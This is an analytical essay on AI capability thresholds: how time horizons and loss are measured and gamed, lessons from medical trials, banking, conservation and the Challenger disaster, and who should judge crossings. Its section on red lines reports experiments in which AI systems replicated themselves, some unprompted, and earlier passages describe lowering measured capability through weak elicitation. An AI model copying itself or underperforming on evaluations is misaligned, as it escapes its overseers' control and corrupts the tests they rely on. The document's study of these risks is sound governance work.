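Commenting on David Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected to any limit based on model capability. He argued that a company under such a limit keeps accumulating better methods, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume. He preferred caps on compute, followed by required delays before a company can deploy a new model. Manheim agreed that limiting only pretraining is fundamentally insufficient, and wanted developers to stop all training until they had agreed on rules.

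Stein-Perlman's objection applies most directly to a cap that developers expect to lift. It is weaker against a short pause for auditors to build a better monitor, provided someone has specified in advance what the monitor must be able to do. Pachocki's one example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is not yet specified that precisely.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is closer to what people want to know about automated research, because it comes from models attempting actual work. METR gives a model many tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is

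chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 20 percent of those that take 108. So a 27-hour horizon does not mean that anyone can hand the model three days' work and rely on the result.

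The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Progress this fast makes the horizon harder to measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks hard enough for it to fail. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing longer tasks requires skilled people to spend days on each one. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks over eight hours, and it estimated the rest.

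As a result, the error is large. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate before the tasks were added, and still 2.3 times afterward. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

Suppose a company had promised to act when its model's horizon reached 40 hours, and the measured horizon was 27 hours with the same relative error. On the central estimate, the model would reach the threshold in about two months if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months. But the upper end of the range is 62 hours, so the model might have passed the threshold already. The company could therefore cite the same measurement to justify either waiting or acting.

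It is even harder to judge whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary research. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and such tasks are also the easiest to put in a test. METR has added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

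*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside two companies. Naam extrapolates the trend using capabilities-index scores and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for September's leading models. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real research work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and Naam acknowledges objections to his comparison, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that a horizon measured on tidy tasks can't be read directly as the length of job a model can take over.

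### What a limit does to the measure

All of these patterns come from a period when no developer had to keep its models below a limit. According to Goodhart's law, which dates from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

A score depends partly on the construct it is meant to measure and partly on other things. For example, a model's loss depends on how well it predicts text, but also on its tokenizer and the choice of test text. As long as nobody has a reason to change the tokenizer or the test text, differences in loss mostly reflect differences between models. Once there is a limit on the score, developers have a reason to change them, and the score becomes a worse measure of the construct even though the formula is the same.

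Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model's loss is infinite, because it gives that letter a probability of zero and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this at once, but a developer could be subtler. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.69 to give one common symbol a probability of only one in a million. If that symbol makes up 1 percent of the text, each appearance has a loss of 13.8, and the average loss rises to about 0.82. By this measure the model would look weaker than the ones that first solved open mathematical problems, although a few more hours of training could undo the change.

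Auditors could read the training code, or retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. They would find it harder to judge a change that has an innocent explanation. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because it sincerely believes this makes them better, even though it could worsen the ordinary loss.

Stein-Perlman thinks developers could easily raise a model's loss without much harm to the abilities they care about. Manheim accepts that this is trivial for someone who sabotages the result on a known text, but thinks loss is harder to corrupt than most other plausible measures. His view has some support, because developers need an accurate loss to forecast how strong their models will be. A company that reported a false figure would therefore also have to keep the true one, and an auditor with access to its systems could look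 for it. A base model is also less likely to perform badly on purpose than a finished model that has learned to recognize tests.

A limit can also weaken a measure without anyone cheating. Kaplan predicts that companies would respond to a limit on loss by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Every reported loss would still be accurate, but models with a given loss would become more capable than they were when people chose the limit. A limit on operations has the same effect, because it rewards anyone who finds a more efficient method.

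A company wants its model to have a long time horizon when selling it but a short one when facing a restriction, and it can get a shorter measurement just by putting less effort into elicitation. If METR publishes a single figure that both customers and regulators use, those two motives partly offset each other.

### Using several numbers

Both sides of the debate over loss want more than one measure. Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements." Kaplan would track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also calls for independent testers and for evaluators inside the companies, and suggests that regulators' scrutiny might deter gaming.

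Suppose each of three measures has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If crossing any one limit triggers a response, the chance that all three miss is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each measure has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

The misses won't be independent if the measures share a weakness. A capabilities index and a time horizon both come from tests of a finished model, so poor elicitation lowers both, but it doesn't affect the loss or the count of operations. Reinforcement learning barely shows up in the loss but shows up clearly in the tests. Combining a count of operations, a loss and a test of finished models should therefore resist manipulation better than using three tests of the same kind. An auditor can also compare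 the figures, and a model with an unusually poor loss and a very long time horizon would deserve a closer look.

Developers would still have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict, as they often will. With hypothetical limits of 0.89 on loss and 140 on Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 in Kaplan's comparison would cross only the loss limit, while o1 and o3 would cross only the index limit. All three models would trigger the response if crossing either limit were enough, but none would if both were required. A company that waits for the results before choosing between these rules has the same freedom that Anthropic had when its biology tests of Claude Opus 4 conflicted.

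## Does committing in advance change what people do later?

When a medical trial measures many outcomes, its researchers can choose which one to count, much as a company can when its tests conflict. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of looking helpful on any one outcome, and a trial measures twelve independent outcomes, the drug has a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent, chance of looking helpful on at least one. Since 2000, US researchers have had a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, where they state in advance which outcome will count. Psychologists, bank regulators and conservationists have also tried committing in advance, and some of the results can be measured.

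### Trials before and after the registry

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (R. Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8 percent). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

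Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods, and drug companies had helped pay for or supply nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish cause.

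Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57 to 8 percent, but there are other reasons not to credit it with the whole drop. Of the 25 later trials in their data, 18 first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so in many cases researchers must have registered a trial that was already under way. Very large trials also tend not to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 120 of them, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

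### Outcome switching

A registry does little unless somebody compares its records with the published papers. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they say so. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared changes. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new.

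Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. JAMA's editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The New England Journal's editors said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial.

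Editors at Annals of Internal Medicine replied that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship," because researchers sometimes choose a poor outcome and realize it later. That does happen, but the standard already lets them change outcomes if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues did this in their own study, adding two outcomes after it began and declaring both.

The figure of 58 out of 67 overstates the problem because it includes any undeclared change, however small. Thirteen of the trials did not report a planned main outcome. Researchers seem to have treated the main outcome as a firmer commitment than the rest, which fits Kaplan and Irvin's finding that registered trials rarely reported success on their main outcome.

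### Boards that can stop a trial

Many trials also have rules for stopping early, which an independent board of doctors and statisticians usually applies. The board sees the results as they accumulate, while the researchers normally don't. The rules have to allow for repeated looks at the data. If a board tests a useless drug five times during a trial, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive each time, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14 percent. A common design with five looks therefore sets a very strict threshold at the first, a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, and loosens it to nearly the usual 5 percent by the last. A developer that tests model after model against the same threshold has a similar problem with false alarms.

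Two trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list ended this way. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. Researchers testing these drugs stopped using two of them in 1989, after an average of ten months, when 7.7 percent of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0 percent on placebo. In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended stopping a trial of estrogen and progestin after 5.2 of its planned 8.5 years. Breast cancer cases had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall harms outweighed the benefits. The same board had seen early signs of heart problems in 2000 and 2001, and each time it had the participants informed and let the trial continue. So the board used both a fixed limit and its own judgment. These are famous cases, however, so we can't infer from them how often boards continue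 a trial after it crosses a limit.

### Registered reports in psychology

Some journals offer a stricter form of preregistration called a registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. The researchers can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

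In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared how often the data supported the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and in 152 ordinary psychology papers. *Preregistration in practice* presents their result alongside two other comparisons.

| Researchers | What they compared with ordinary papers | Positive results with a prior commitment | Positive results in ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
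| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Preregistered studies, including registered reports | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Preregistered studies, including registered reports | 64% | 79% |

These researchers were not randomly assigned to a format. Many registered reports repeat an earlier study, often because someone doubts it, and that alone would lower the success rate. Researchers using the ordinary format also never submit some of their failed studies, so some of the gap comes from which studies get published rather than from anyone changing a hypothesis.

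Registered reports, the strictest format, show the largest gap, which makes sense because researchers gain little from a positive result once the journal has promised to publish. But Schäfer and Schwarz found effects of similar size in registered reports and in other preregistered studies, so the evidence that strictness makes the difference is mixed. The strict format doesn't seem to make research less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as much more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and about equally creative.

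### Bank capital

US banking law is a closer model for a safety threshold than study registration is, because it commits regulators to act, while registration commits researchers to report.

*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying causes. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In testimony also titled *Bank Supervision*, GAO said regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases, and called for a "tripwire system" of required responses.

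Congress created such a system that year, called "prompt corrective action." Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what would remain for a bank's owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. A bank that drops into the third category must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Regulators must normally close a bank in the lowest category within 90 days.

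The system got its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of three federal agencies, found that 489 of 8,494 banks fell below the minimum. Regulators generally kept the commitment by taking the steps the law required, and the rules limited both leniency and gambling by failing banks. But 291 of the 489 banks failed. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), every bank that failed after going through the process cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of the bank's assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that hadn't gone through it.

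The main problem was that the trigger was based on capital, which falls late. A bank's capital falls only after it has made risky loans, borrowers have stopped paying, and the bank has admitted the loss. Some banks were slow to admit losses, which delayed the trigger further. Congress made capital the trigger even though GAO had already complained in 1991 that regulators concentrated on capital and neglected the causes of its decline.

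Regulators had earlier warning signs, since more than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. Another section of the 1991 law allowed regulators to act on problems such as bad loans and weak management but didn't require it, and only one of the four regulators used it much. The law therefore required action only on the late measure, and GAO found that regulators responded inconsistently to the earlier signs.

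Regulators replied that the system made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. They may be right, since a study of failed banks leaves out the banks that stayed sound because they feared the rules. Still, the problem of late action persisted. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards on management and risk may have delayed stronger action against Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve had also not finished an early intervention rule that Congress had required in 2010.

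### The last pipistrelles

Officials on Christmas Island, an Australian territory, had plenty of early warning but no duty to act on it. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) traces the decline of the island's pipistrelle, a bat. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed that its numbers were falling. The *National Recovery Plan for the Christmas Island Pipistrelle* (Schulz and Lumsden, 2004) led to intensive monitoring but carried a disclaimer that those involved had "not necessarily committed to undertaking specific actions."

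By 2006 the population had fallen by more than 80 percent, and the government listed the bat as critically endangered. Scientists urged the environment minister to capture the remaining bats for breeding, but the listing didn't require anyone to do so. In January 2009, when perhaps 20 bats were left, researchers warned that the species would be gone by June unless someone caught them at once. The minister recommended a trial with a similar species first, although people had known how to keep related bats for over 40 years. The government decided on July 1 to attempt a capture. In August the rescuers found one bat, which they couldn't catch, and on August 26 they recorded its last call.

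Martin and colleagues contrast this with the orange-bellied parrot, another endangered Australian species. In March 2010 its recovery team concluded that the parrot would probably die out in the wild within three to five years, and within a day the team began expanding the captive population. The comparison supports acting quickly, but not necessarily setting triggers in advance, because the parrot team hadn't set any either. It had the authority to make recommendations that governments followed, and it already had about 170 parrots in captivity. Several of the researchers had worked on the two species, and they attribute the difference mostly to leadership and accountability.

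A trigger might have saved the bats, though it could have done harm elsewhere. Brown, Tambyah and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, built a model that recommends when to take an entire species into captivity. The model lowers its estimate of success in the wild each time a year of protection fails:

chance that next year's protection works = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

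Here *n* is the number of years in which protection has failed. The estimate starts at 50 percent and falls to 20 percent after three failures and 10 percent after eight. The model compares this with the chance that captive breeding works, which Brown and colleagues put at 75 percent, and also accounts for a preference for wild animals over captive ones.

When run on past data, the model recommended capturing the pipistrelles six years before the population reached zero. It also mistakenly recommended capturing all of Australia's northern hairy-nosed wombats in 1985, the year they began to recover in the wild. Capturing animals can kill them. In 1924, scientists accidentally killed ten of the last 14 known toolache wallabies while trying to rescue them.

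Managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park have kept a trigger system going since the 1990s. They set upper and lower limits, called thresholds of potential concern, for indicators of the park's ecological health. Crossing a limit prompts action or further investigation, and staff audit and revise the limits. Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn (2025), in *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning*, credit the wider approach with moving parks from reacting to problems toward planning for them. However, they helped develop that approach, and there is no similar park without thresholds to compare Kruger with.

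### The shuttle's seals

NASA had both an early warning sign and a formal limit, but neither prevented the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After flights that damaged the rings, engineers investigated, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive, and concluded that the damage was within that limit. They came to expect erosion that had once suggested a faulty design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their organization's rules, and that each step had looked reasonable to them.

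In April 1985, gas burned through a primary seal in a space shuttle booster and damaged the backup seal. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launching. But the booster project's manager, who had imposed the constraint, also had the power to waive it, and he waived it for flight after flight. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found no system that ensured all levels of management heard about such waivers.

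The night before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the forecast was for temperatures around freezing, and engineers at the company that built the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The discussion that night had focused on flights with damaged seals, and the damage on those flights showed no clear pattern with temperature. The commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found damaged seals on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

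The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Vaughan's reading put too much weight on culture and too little on power, since managers had overruled engineers who objected. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe, so the damage had not become normal to him. Engineers also routinely reinterpret odd results, often correctly, and historians have far less reason to study flights that returned safely. The waivers are a problem on either reading, because one manager could set the constraint aside without persuading anyone outside the project.

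### When people kept their commitments

| Commitment | Public record | Outside checker | Cost of deviating | Early indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Yes | Journals, inconsistently | Low | Not relevant | Researchers often changed outcomes without saying so |
| Registered reports | Usually | Reviewers and editor | Possible loss of promised publication | Not relevant | Far fewer positive results |
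| Bank capital rules | Yes | Government regulators | Breach of law | No | Regulators mostly complied, too late to prevent losses |
| Pipistrelle recovery plan | Yes | None with power to act | None | Yes | Three years of delay |
| Shuttle launch constraint | No | None outside the project | Low | Yes | Repeated waivers |

Five cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since a checker and a penalty tend to come together. A public record evidently isn't enough, because journals still published papers that departed from the trial registry, which was open to everyone. An early indicator isn't enough either, as the bat and seal cases show. The banking rules met the first three conditions and still disappointed, because strict enforcement can't make up for a measure that changes too late. The parrot case suggests another condition, that someone already has the means and authority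 to respond.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The encouraging results from psychology are weak evidence of whether a company will keep an expensive promise. A researcher who reports a failed hypothesis still gets a publication, while a developer that halts work on a model could lose customers to its competitors. Unlike banks, which can't rewrite the law that sets their capital requirements, Anthropic can revise its own threshold for AI research, and it did so four times in two years.

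Evidence about which warning signs to trust is also scarcer in AI. After more than 300 bank failures, GAO could check which early indicators had predicted them. Only a few AI models have come near a serious threshold, and none has caused the kind of catastrophe the thresholds describe, so nobody can test AI indicators this way.

The effect of the response is often uncertain too. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program* recommends triggering an action at a fixed threshold when the action's effects are already well understood. For example, a manager who wants to keep a grassland open can burn or mow it once shrubs cover a certain share of the ground. Filters against questions about biological weapons come fairly close to meeting this condition, because developers can test how much they block. It is much less clear what a pause by one developer would achieve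 if others continued, or which safeguards would be enough for AI that builds better AI.

AI also leaves less time for delay. Australian officials took about three years to act on the advice to capture the pipistrelles. If the trend METR reported in November 2026 continued for three years, the length of software task that AI models can complete would double ten times, making it about a thousand times as long.

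## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing and drew up a list of red lines, abilities they thought no AI system should have. One was autonomous replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself without human help. Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had crossed that line. But OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and rated them at the lowest level of risk, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

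### A red line without a judge

The meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, as they did during the Cold War to avert nuclear war. The replication line, reprinted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance." Senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The scientists also proposed measures to keep AI from crossing the lines, but they did not choose a test to detect a crossing or say who should run it.

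In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues chose their own test for self-replication. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both weaker than the leading models of the time. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy of the model was running at the end, which happened in half of the trials with Llama and nine out of ten with Qwen.

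The team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves. It also explained why other evaluators had not found this ability. Those evaluators had divided replication into subtasks and found that models lacked the planning and persistence to finish some of them. The Fudan team instead had models attempt the whole process.

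The Fudan process was easier than escaping from a company, because each model began with access to its own weights and a computer to run them on. An escaping system would have to get its weights past the company's security, find and pay for computers elsewhere, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. The experiment is good evidence that these models could copy and start complicated software unaided, but weak evidence that they could spread out of control.

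Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on more of those obstacles in April 2025 with a set of tasks called RepliBench. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The institute still concluded that no model it had tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, because models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. By December 2025, it put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, but thought replication was unlikely to work in real conditions.

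These results are compatible, and the wording of the red line doesn't make clear which one matters. Taken literally, the red line covers any system that can copy itself, however easy the circumstances. But the Fudan researchers had told the models to replicate, which could count as explicit human approval. The follow-up also described cases in which a system copied itself without being told to.

No government or company had promised to do anything if a system crossed the line. Anyone could already download both of the original Fudan models, so nobody could have recalled them. Discussion of red lines continued much as before. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control among seven areas where participants in a meeting wanted red lines, and notes that not everyone agreed with the specific proposals.

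The scientists had already suggested a better arrangement at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that developers must demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Under that rule, Meta and Alibaba would have had to argue that their models could not replicate themselves, and an official would have had to accept or reject the argument.

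### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a much stronger reason to agree on a judge, because for years a great deal of money under their contract depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause through the companies' public statements. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies," and Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it didn't specify how many kinds of work to count or how to compare performance. TechRadar describes the clause as vague and says that only OpenAI could trigger it.

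A 2023 agreement, reported by The Information a year later, replaced that definition with a financial one. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can calculate profits, but profits are a poor measure of general ability. A company could earn that much from one narrow product, or it could build a system with every human ability and earn little because competitors sold something similar cheaply.

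In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Less depended on the decision than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. The announcement did not say who would choose the panel, what definition it would apply, or what evidence it would see.

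The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. Under terms they announced on April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison concluded that the clause no longer had any effect. OpenAI's president said in September that he thought the company had reached AGI, but by then no payment to Microsoft seems to have depended on whether he was right.

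The expert panel apparently never had to rule, so the clause is no evidence of how well such a panel works. But two companies with large legal departments and a shared interest in certainty chose fixed dates and a cap over a disputed judgment about capability. They could do that because they only had to divide money between themselves. People who set a safety threshold can't replace it with a date so easily, because the danger depends on what the model can do. The people at risk also take no part in the negotiation.

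### How people settle bets over wording

Public bets offer a little evidence about what happens when someone has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years an AI image generator would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. They agreed on five scenes, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, and on how many the AI had to get right. Three months later Alexander announced he had won. The version of Google's Imagen he relied on did not produce pictures of people, so he had accepted robots instead. The reader and many others objected, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew all five scenes, and he claimed the win again.

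The two had been unusually precise, but neither had foreseen a program that wouldn't draw people. Alexander, who stood to win, was the first to rule on whether the substitution counted. Waiting for a better model solved the problem with little harm. But when the question is whether a model is dangerous, the danger may grow while people wait for a clearer case.

A larger dispute arose in 2025 on the betting site Polymarket, where people wagered more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black outfit that many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed questions to a vote among holders of a digital token, and they decided that the outfit did not count. Token holders could vote on questions they had bet on. Better evidence would not have helped, because everyone had seen the same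 photographs but disagreed about the meaning of "suit", which the rules did not define.

The forecasting site Metaculus can annul a question if its wording is too ambiguous, so that nobody wins or loses. A safety threshold has no such neutral outcome, because a developer either uses the model during the dispute or doesn't. Most forecasting questions resolve without trouble, and these two bets are well known because they went wrong. But AI thresholds, such as "meaningful" help to a novice, are usually worded more loosely than a list of five pictures.

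### Five possible judges

A good judge understands the model, can see the relevant evidence, and doesn't gain or lose from the answer. No candidate has all three.

| Judge | Knowledge | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best | Complete | Loses money if a crossing delays a product |
| An evaluator under contract | Skilled at testing, less familiar with the model | What the contract allows | Wants the developer to hire it again |
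| An evaluator embedded in the company | Skilled at testing, and learns from daily contact with staff | Close to an employee's | Depends on who pays, and may grow loyal to colleagues |
| A regulator | Limited by its staff and equipment | Whatever the law lets it demand | No sales to lose, but open to political pressure and lobbying |
| An expert panel | Broad, but may not know the model | What others submit to it | Small if members have no ties to the industry |

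The most common worry is about who pays the evaluator. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) described AI evaluators as a new profession that audits systems on behalf of the companies that make them. When the article appeared in October 2026, California's governor had just signed one law creating a registry of evaluators and another setting standards for the organizations that would employ them. He had also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies and define an adequate audit. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators.

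The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would stop a developer from withholding the fee because of an unwelcome result, but an evaluator who reports that a threshold has been crossed might still lose next year's contract.

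In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how such incentives affect pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange in AI, because judging whether a model can speed up research is harder than measuring smoke. But a common fund and assigned evaluators would be simple to copy, especially with so few leading developers.

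Embedded evaluators address a different weakness, which is that outside evaluators usually see only the model and documents that the developer hands over. An evaluator working inside the company can ask engineers what worries them, watch how the company uses unreleased models, and notice tests omitted from the report. This access matters most for automated AI research, because a company can reach that threshold with a model it never sells. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators with "employee-like access" and said that the company had begun working with some.

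Evaluators need independence as well as access, however. METR saw a great deal inside Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove the most informative evidence from the published study. An embedded evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who may report only to its managers, has little more power than a worried employee. Evaluators who spend months with a team may also come to share its assumptions, as the shuttle engineers' managers did about damaged seals. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with that, though they would know each company less well.

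A regulator can demand evidence and give orders, but it may lack the staff to use those powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, noted that a requirement to test models before release would be binding only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could keep up with new models. It added that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

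Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance group Fathom, disagrees. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, he argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of independent verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, would keep up. Competition does reward speed and skill, but it also rewards leniency when developers choose their own verifiers, as it did in Gujarat. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would counter this only if outcomes came often enough to show which verifiers were careless, and catastrophes are rare.

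It makes sense to divide the job. Evaluators who work inside the company but are chosen and paid by someone else would gather the evidence. A public official would then have to rule on it by a deadline and publish the reasons. A standing panel of experts would be most useful for settling disputes over wording, since it could interpret a threshold before anyone had a result to defend. Medical trials divide the work in a similar way, using independent boards. This arrangement is slower than letting the developer decide, and it still needs a rule for what the developer may do while waiting for the official's decision.

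### What Congress is considering

The federal government already blocks some model releases. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly doing so "based on unspecified criteria." American developers are thus judged without a published threshold, whereas the scientists in Beijing had a threshold but no one to decide whether it had been crossed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

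Members of Congress have made three main proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Evidence for a crossing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organizations | Their evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | The government, which can block a dangerous model |
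| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Their evaluations, before release | The government, which must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal or external use, against government standards | The Commerce Secretary, who can block a release |

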